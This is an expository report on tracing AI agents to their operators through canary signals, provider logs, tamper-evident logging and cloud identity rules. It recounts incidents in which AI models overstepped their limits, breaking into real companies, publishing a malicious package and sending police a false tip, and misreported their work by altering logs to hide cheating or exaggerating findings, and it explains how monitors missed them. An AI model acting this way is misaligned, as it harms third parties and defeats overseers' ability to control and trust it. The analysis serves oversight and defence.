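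Forum threads gave weaker results than chats, because longer texts contain more patterns by coincidence. To reduce false matches to about 1%, the researchers had to require 13 of the 20 signals, which lowered detection to about 73%.

The perfect score in the hacking challenges is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers discarded any test page on which their classifier could not find at least one planted pattern. This guaranteed a score of 100% before rewording. Rewording also reduced the agent's success rate much less here than the filter had. The rate fell from 42% to 31%, a difference of about five runs in 45, which could be chance. For chats, the paper does not report whether rewording made the agent worse at its task.

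In the chat experiment, the same Qwen model wrote the conversations, inserted the semantic canaries, reworded the text and supplied the internal data the classifier used. Detection may be harder when different models do these jobs, which Chocron and colleagues list as still to be tested.

In tests that searched for lexical canaries in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions (a session is a series of related model calls), search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokens that providers already store was about twice as fast as searching characters. Search time therefore depends on how much traffic the provider handled during the time window, not on the size of its whole archive. A provider can also divide the search among many machines.

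The paper gives no timings for semantic searches, which are likely to need more computing resources. The chat classifier uses 6,656 numbers from inside the model for every token. At two bytes per number, storing these for a 100,000-token conversation would take about 1.3 gigabytes, while the text would fit in less than a megabyte. A text-based classifier, like the one for web pages, doesn't need this storage but has to read every session in the window.

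### False matches in a busy log

A provider that handles 2,000 model calls a second logs 600,000 of them in five minutes. If a semantic canary appears by chance in one call in 1,000, a search for it would return about 600 innocent calls. If the authority plants three such signals and they occur independently, the chance that an innocent call contains all three is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion, and the expected number of false matches falls to 0.0006. If the authority instead plants five signals and accepts any three, it can still match the agent's call when two are lost, and the expected number of false matches rises only to about 0.006.

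These figures are far too low if the signals tend to occur together. One of the paper's web patterns creates urgency with countdown timers and low-stock warnings, and another imitates an online shop. Many ordinary pages do both. Suppose a call containing the first signal has a one in ten chance of containing the second, and a call with both has a one in ten chance of containing the third. The search then returns 600 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 6 innocent calls. If the three always occur together, it returns 600, as if the authority had planted only one. Choosing the signals at random does not prevent this, because they are correlated in the provider's ordinary traffic.

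The experiments do not settle whether semantic canaries are precise enough for a large provider. At the 1% false-match rate seen in the chats, a window of 600,000 sessions would produce 6,000 false matches. The test on 7,000 web pages produced none, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 2,300, which would produce some 260 false matches in the same window. Chocron and colleagues propose that the provider rank the candidates and have staff review a short list. Repeating the procedure with new signals should also help, since few innocent accounts would match by chance every time.

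Random codes almost never match by chance, but an exact match shows only that the code appeared in a session. If the bus driver pasted the messages into a chatbot and asked for advice, the code would appear under the driver's own account. Hugging Face staff did something similar in July, when they gave the attack logs to commercial models. A reviewer who read the surrounding conversation could probably tell these users from the agent, which is a good reason not to suspend accounts automatically.

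### What the protocol takes for granted

The protocol covers only agents whose model calls go through a provider that links them to an account. This includes agents using open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, but not agents whose operators run the model themselves. If the calls go through a reseller, the account may be the reseller's. The provider must also still have the text of the calls when the request arrives. OpenAI would have no text to search for customers with Zero Data Retention, although an authority could send the signal in advance and ask the provider to check calls as they came in.

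Chocron and colleagues assume that providers search faithfully and do not warn the customer, because a provider that lied or tipped off a customer would face severe consequences. That deterrent works only if someone can discover the lie. The authority cannot distinguish a false report of "no match" from a true one, or from a case where the signal never reached the model. The provider may also have a stake in the answer, as in the July intrusion, where it was also the operator. An authority could check for false reports by running its own agents, planting canaries for them, and seeing whether the provider reports a match.

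Getting a signal to the agent is difficult in a fast attack, because an agent that has finished its work won't read anything new. A partial remedy is to search the provider's logs for something the agent has already read. Any passage from the agent's input can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough to be unique within the time window, so an unusual file name on the victim's server might work. The researchers have not fully tested whether an authority could predict where to leave a signal for agents that choose their own destinations.

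A government could also abuse the power to search by putting a unique phrase on a dissident website and asking providers whose agents had read it. The provider keeps each request secret from the operator, so the people affected could not object. Chocron and colleagues recognise the danger of surveillance and retaliation. They would limit requests to authenticated bodies with a legitimate basis, cap the number of requests, record them for audit and have the provider review each case before it reveals a name. The strength of these safeguards would depend largely on which bodies the providers accept as authorities. Where the police pursue dissidents, a police request could meet every formal condition and still be an abuse.

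### How model providers find misuse now

Model providers can look for misuse in their own logs without a canary. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company, which develops the Claude models, discovered itself. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the attack in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

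Here the provider could identify victims because details of the targets had passed through its model. But the logs did not reliably show what the attackers had achieved, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

Model providers now routinely ban accounts for misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found and Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part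 of the rise. Neither company's count shows how much misuse goes unnoticed, so the counts are not enough to determine whether providers need more outside help.

Individual cases suggest that outside leads can help a model provider find misuse in its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted an investigation of a Cambodia-based network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led the company to an account behind a covert Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The address worked much like a lexical canary, since the same string appeared in what the victims received and in the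 provider's records.

Users sometimes supply the missing context themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about the operation's own security. More often, the provider sees only one stage of the work. Anthropic can observe people planning an influence campaign and writing its material, but once the campaign goes live, it has to rely on public research and data from other platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different companies' models at different points in their work. A search of one provider's logs could then miss the relevant session, and a ban by that provider would leave the operators' accounts with other companies active.

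Stolen credentials are a more serious problem for any method that traces an agent to an account. In one campaign that Anthropic investigated, a hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. In another, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. As with the stolen credentials at Hugging Face, the logs pointed to the legitimate owner, and a canary would have led investigators to the same victim. The provider could still have disabled the key and interrupted the attack, but finding the operator would have required other evidence, such as the network addresses the requests came from.

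## How reliable the records are: Anthropic's transcripts and Microsoft's audit log

When a criminal uses a stolen API key, the model provider's log can be complete and unaltered and still point to the wrong person. That is one of five ways in which a record can fail an investigator:

- The service never recorded the event.
- Someone altered or removed the entry. OpenAI's models tried to do this to hide cheating, although no attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors received.
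- The entry names the wrong actor, as it may when several agents share a credential.
- The provider deleted the entry before anyone asked for it.
- Nobody read the entry.

Cryptographers have worked on altered log entries for decades and have good tools against them. But in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the companies mostly had usable records and did not look at them in time.

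### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations.

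All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on evaluations, had built the test environments. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

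The transcripts had recorded all of this as it happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that nobody noticed because the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. Sampling works reasonably well for measuring common behaviour but is likely to miss rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500. A random 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including an incident confined to a single run, and a 34% chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise what the transcript showed.

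The outside organisations noticed little more. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity, and Irregular did not know about the open connection. PyPI's automated security systems did remove the package after about an hour. They could do this without identifying the uploader as an agent, because the package itself was recognisably harmful. The removal prevented further installations but did not end the test or alert Anthropic, and PyPI's records would have led to an account that the model had registered to upload the package.

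### The missed batch and the wider search

The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. To finish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had held the evidence of the incident for at least six months when staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

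A reviewer will miss an incident if its transcript is not on the list to be read. Preparing records for an outside reviewer can expose such an omission before the review begins, because someone has to establish what records exist.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cybersecurity evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). It first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, just under 2% of the total.

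The first stage reduces how much text a model has to read in the second. If the average transcript held 20,000 tokens, a model would have to process about 9.6 trillion tokens to read them all, but only 184 billion to read the flagged ones. However, the second stage cannot recover transcripts that the first one misses. The scan misses any contact that leaves no address in the transcript, as can happen when a program that the model wrote makes the connection. A filter for internet access would also miss harm that an agent did entirely inside the company's own network.

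The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search with only a 70% chance of detecting each such incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search is likely to find them more easily than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

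### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete transcript. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

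Some of the new evidence came from resampling experiments, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue once there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These experiments need the full context the model had at each step, which a log of network connections, or of account names and times, does not contain.

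Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The table compares two of these monitors. Auto mode, a safeguard in Claude Code, checks each proposed action and can block it. The offline monitor uses a language model to read transcripts afterwards, then applies a second filter.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
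|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about half the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. For the research model, however, the monitor depended on the reasoning and flagged none of the actions or results. It would therefore be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate a warning from either run.

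An agent that writes openly about its actions can still be hard to monitor. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and the model described what it was doing. But a monitor that accepted the model's description of its surroundings would have let the attack continue.

Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably to instructions that described a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of hacking tests because they flag so much. Even when the company scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Anthropic has since built a monitor for evaluations that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and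 alerts a person. The monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, which is expected because Anthropic designed it in response to them.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they correctly traced an alert but let the run continue.

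### A false police tip that two organisations had on file

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases. Claude models had exploited basic flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their tools. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said those it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

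Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about the killing and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

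Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then it had gone unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

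Two organisations therefore had accurate records of the same event for more than two months without reading them. The spam filter limited the harm, since no detective spent time on the tip, but it also made it less likely that anyone would ask who sent it. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so even an attentive reader at the police department would have seen only an anonymous tip. Anyone who read Anthropic's transcript would have known at once that the tip was false and which model had written it.

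*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Checking the monitoring before restoring access is sensible, but the company had already given agents access to the public web for months without knowing what they submitted there.

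### METR's judgement of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders usually have to judge a company's monitoring from the company's own description of it. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

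METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which described the monitoring, and did not see the transcripts that the monitors examined. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins has better terms, which give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

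### File access missing from Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can draw on a company's documents to answer an employee's questions. The company's audit log is supposed to list the files Copilot used. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording the access, so reading more of the log would not have revealed it.

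Korman says that he reported the flaw to Microsoft on 4 July, and that Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it in mid-August. Microsoft did not give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later added that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

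The fix corrected later entries but could not restore the missing ones. A company investigating a leak from before August 2025 might find no sign in the log that Copilot had opened a document and wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to read it. Only Microsoft could warn all its customers that their older logs were unreliable on this point, so its decision not to notify them is hard to defend. The flaw affected even customers that had done everything right, because they depended on Microsoft for both the assistant and the record of what it did.

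### Hash chains and Merkle trees

If an entry does reach the log, cryptography can reveal later changes to it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

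Take a log of four entries from the pottery teacher's agent: it checked a domain name (*e*₁), bought the name (*e*₂), uploaded a page (*e*₃) and pointed the name at the page (*e*₄). In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

- *h*₁ = H(*e*₁)
- *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂)
- *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)
- *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, *e*₄)

If someone changes the price in *e*₂, then *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ change too. An auditor who has kept the original *h*₄ can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches. The auditor needs that copy because whoever controls the whole log can change *e*₂ and recompute all the hashes that follow, which makes the chain consistent again. The log's owner therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it doesn't control, and the log is protected only up to the last hash sent.

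A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To confirm that *e*₂ belongs to the log, the auditor needs *h*₁ and every entry after *e*₂. In a log of a million entries, that could be nearly the whole log, including entries about other customers.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four entries:

- The bottom row is *a* = H(*e*₁), *b* = H(*e*₂), *c* = H(*e*₃) and *d* = H(*e*₄).
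- The middle row is *p* = H(*a*, *b*) and *q* = H(*c*, *d*).
- The root is *r* = H(*p*, *q*).

An auditor who has the root *r* can check *e*₃ without seeing the other three entries. The log's owner supplies *e*₃ and two hashes, *d* and *p*. The auditor computes *c* from *e*₃, then *q* from *c* and *d*, then a root from *p* and *q*. If that root equals *r*, the entry belongs to the log.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. Four entries need two hashes, eight need three, and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) need 20, which take up 640 bytes. The tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

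Short log entries are easy to guess, so an outsider could hash likely entries and compare the results with the hashes in a proof. Adding a random value to each entry prevents this. A dishonest owner could also keep two versions of the log and show different roots to different auditors, so auditors have to compare the roots they receive.

### What a valid tree leaves out

Suppose the pottery agent had also sent the teacher's customer list to a stranger, and the software had not logged it. The tree over the four logged entries would still be valid and every proof would succeed, because a hash protects only the data it was computed from. Similarly, if Microsoft had stored its audit log in a Merkle tree, the tree would have preserved entries with the file names missing.

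False entries have the same protection as true ones. If an agent's software reports an invented tool result, as happened in some of the OpenAI transcripts, the tree will prove that nobody has changed that entry since. An entry made with a stolen credential will still name the wrong person.

Numbering an agent's actions can reveal some omissions from a log. If the agent's software numbers each action before sending it to the logging service, a jump from 17 to 19 means an entry is missing. This doesn't help if the software never numbered the action. Comparing two independently kept logs is a stronger check, because an omission would have to occur in both to go unnoticed. Hugging Face's investigators did something close to this when they matched the agents' commands with the company's own platform logs.

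A better arrangement is to make the action impossible unless it is logged. Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, works roughly this way. Major browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. For an agent, the operator could keep the credential for a payment service in a separate gateway program, which would log each request before adding the credential and sending it on. The agent could not make an unlogged payment through that service unless it obtained its own credential. It could still pay through a different service, so the completeness of the log depends on whether the agent can switch services as well as on cryptography.

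### What tamper evidence costs

For an agent that makes a few hundred tool calls, hashing itself adds little time or storage. An ordinary processor can hash a one-kilobyte entry in a few millionths of a second, while a model call usually takes seconds. A full Merkle tree over a million entries contains nearly two million hashes, which take up about 64 megabytes. If the entries occupy a gigabyte, the tree adds roughly 6%.

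Tamper-evident logging has more overhead on the computer where the agent runs, because an operating system can produce many events every second. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues point out that existing tamper-evident systems lose a lot of data under heavy load, so they can cause omissions while guarding against alterations. Their system, Nitro, performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier ones under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in realistic conditions, with almost no lost data. They designed it for computer logs in general, but an agent that runs thousands of commands would produce the same kind of load.

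### How long a record has to last

Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it still had the transcript in August. A log with a 30-day limit, like OpenAI's default for customers' API use, would have lost the record by the beginning of March. Microsoft's standard audit service, which keeps entries for 180 days by default, would have lost it by the end of July. A record of the false police tip would have survived under the 180-day limit but not the 30-day one. Retention periods long enough for routine abuse checks can be too short for incidents that nobody is looking for yet.

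Stored as plain text, 481 million transcripts would take up about 38 terabytes, assuming 20,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token. That is a modest amount for a company that runs large data centres. The internal model data used to search chats for semantic canaries would take up more than 3,000 times as much space. A provider could therefore keep the text for a year and still be unable to run such a search without passing the text through the same model again to recompute the data.

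Privacy is often the stronger reason to delete a conversation, but a provider can delete it and still keep its 32-byte hash, along with the account and the time. If the customer or a victim later produces a copy, the provider can use the hash to check whether it is genuine. The conversation is lost if nobody else kept a copy, because it cannot be reconstructed from the hash.

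## Cloud providers: the ROME training incident and customer identity checks

Anthropic held the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before anyone had a reason to read them. The developers of ROME, an AI agent for programming and other computer work, also had evidence of their agent's misbehaviour in their logs, but they looked for it only after an alert from Alibaba Cloud, their cloud provider (a company that rents out computers in its data centres). *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes the incident. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the developers were affiliated with Alibaba, so they had closer ties to their provider than most customers do.

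### How a firewall exposed the agent

The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks, software scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts ran in sandboxes whose software had its own controls on outbound network connections.

The first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, a service that checks a customer's network traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

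The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their own system records and the logs of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the tool calls that led to the traffic. The agent had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. In one case, it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Its prompts contained no request for either action, and its tasks did not require them.

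Repeated alerts make this kind of matching much more convincing. If an agent runs code a tenth of the time, one unrelated alert has a one in ten chance of falling within those periods, but the chance that five all do is one in 100,000.

The firewall recorded activity that training scores leave out. A score measures whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that repairs a program and also mines cryptocurrency may score as well as one that only repairs the program. The firewall's alerts showed that servers were making forbidden connections, and when, but the developers needed their own logs to determine whether an intruder or the agent was responsible and which training episode the traffic came from.

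Even those logs do not establish why the agent did it. The developers regard the behaviour as a side effect of optimising the agent for its tasks, but their account of the incident describes no experiment that tests this. It also omits the dates, the number of episodes and the amount of computing time lost.

The alert was useful because it reached a customer who wanted to stop the activity. A criminal deliberately using agents to mine cryptocurrency would have ignored it. To stop such a customer, the provider has to recognise the misuse without the customer's help, and it has to know who the customer is to hold anyone responsible.

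### What a cloud provider can observe

Like the server host in the pottery example, a cloud provider knows which account is paying, how long a machine runs and which addresses it contacts. The provider also knows what type of machine the customer rents and how much data it exchanges with each address.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing information and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to recognise certain kinds of work, such as training a very large model, and to estimate how much computing the work used. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as what data the customer trained a model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

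Because of encryption, the cloud provider may see that a server contacted a model provider's API two hundred times in an hour, but not the prompts it sent. Cloud providers also isolate customers by dividing physical computers into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The customer controls the software inside its virtual machine. The provider controls the physical computer and could often inspect the virtual machine's memory, but customers pay for the assurance that it won't. Some providers offer confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a customer's memory encrypted while programs run, so that even the provider cannot read it.

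Despite all this, a large training run stands out because of its size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run at that threshold would take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. On 30,000 chips it would last 96 days, and at $2 per chip-hour it would cost almost $140 million. A provider that rents out that much hardware knows the customer well and has probably negotiated a contract with it.

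The pottery teacher's agent, by contrast, needs only a small server that costs perhaps ten dollars a month, because the model runs on another company's computers. The server spends most of its time waiting for replies, and it sends encrypted requests to an API and a few websites, as many other small servers do. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a rented machine with eight H100s is somewhat more conspicuous, but still uses only 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, about one twelve-thousandth of the training run. This is why the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues relied on compute providers to notice only very large deployments.

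The firewall flagged ROME because mining and network probing produce recognisable traffic, not because of ROME's size. An agent that submits fraudulent orders through ordinary websites would produce no such traffic, and its server host would have little reason to investigate it until someone complained.

### The argument for identity checks and records

Even after someone complains, a provider may be unable to identify a customer who opened an account with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government ensure that cloud providers check their customers' identities, as banks do.

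Their scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, set to include the developers of the most advanced models and exclude most other customers. The government would adjust the threshold over time, since a fixed number would become a less accurate measure of risk as chips and training methods improve. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need enough expertise to design and enforce the scheme with the industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

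Egan and Heim argue that this allows more precise and flexible control than existing proposals. Renting does give more flexible control than selling, because a provider can end a rental the day it learns something alarming about a customer, whereas a manufacturer cannot take back a chip it has sold.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further, and gave cloud providers four roles:

- They secure AI systems against theft and attack.
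- They keep high-level records of who used how much computing power.
- They verify customers' identities and some facts about their work.
- They enforce rules by limiting or refusing service.

Governments already require comparable work from other businesses. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks keep records and block suspicious payments. Some countries also require cloud providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse.

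Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with large models, but two of their examples apply directly to agents. Records linking computing use to real people and companies would help investigators after an incident. A provider could also shut down an AI system that behaved like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. To do this, the provider would need to know which machines to turn off, but not who the operator was.

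An identity check alone would have done little about ROME, because Alibaba Cloud's customer was a genuine research team and the check would have confirmed that. A verified contact could still help in such a case by letting the provider quickly reach someone who could stop the training run. Checks are more valuable against an operator who means harm and wants to stay anonymous, or who would be deterred by having to give a real name.

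### American rules on cloud customers

The United States has considered several such measures. Of the four in the table, only the one on large-scale access to advanced chips has taken effect.

| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's proposed rule for infrastructure providers | Identity checks on foreign customers, and reports on foreign customers who train certain large AI models | Proposed in January 2024, with no sign of a final version |
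| Remote Access Security Act | Power for the Commerce Department to license remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026 and went to the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports from cloud providers about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Commerce Department's interim final rule on remote access | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

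The 2024 proposal came closest to a general identity check. It covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the definition of infrastructure was broad enough to include proxy services, which relay internet traffic, and services that translate domain names into network addresses. Providers would have faced audits, and serious violations could have led to criminal penalties.

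The duty to report AI training was narrower. It applied only if the provider had "knowledge" that a foreign customer's work could produce a large model useful for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately refusing to look. This addresses one weakness of gatekeeping, the incentive to stay ignorant, but only when providers ignore obvious signs.

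*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal implemented a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order, which Trump issued at the end of his first term, still supports identity checks.

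Congress has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress on 30 July, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports on a weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report their suspicions but not require them to.

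Commerce then acted without waiting for the Senate. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position by regulating the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires data centres to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

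The rule is far from a way of monitoring agents, partly because its threshold is so high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. A machine with eight H100s, which could run a capable open-weight agent, reaches about 1% of it. The rule also depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, so a fraudster in Ohio could rent 2,000 chips without coming under it. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

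### How an operator could avoid the checks

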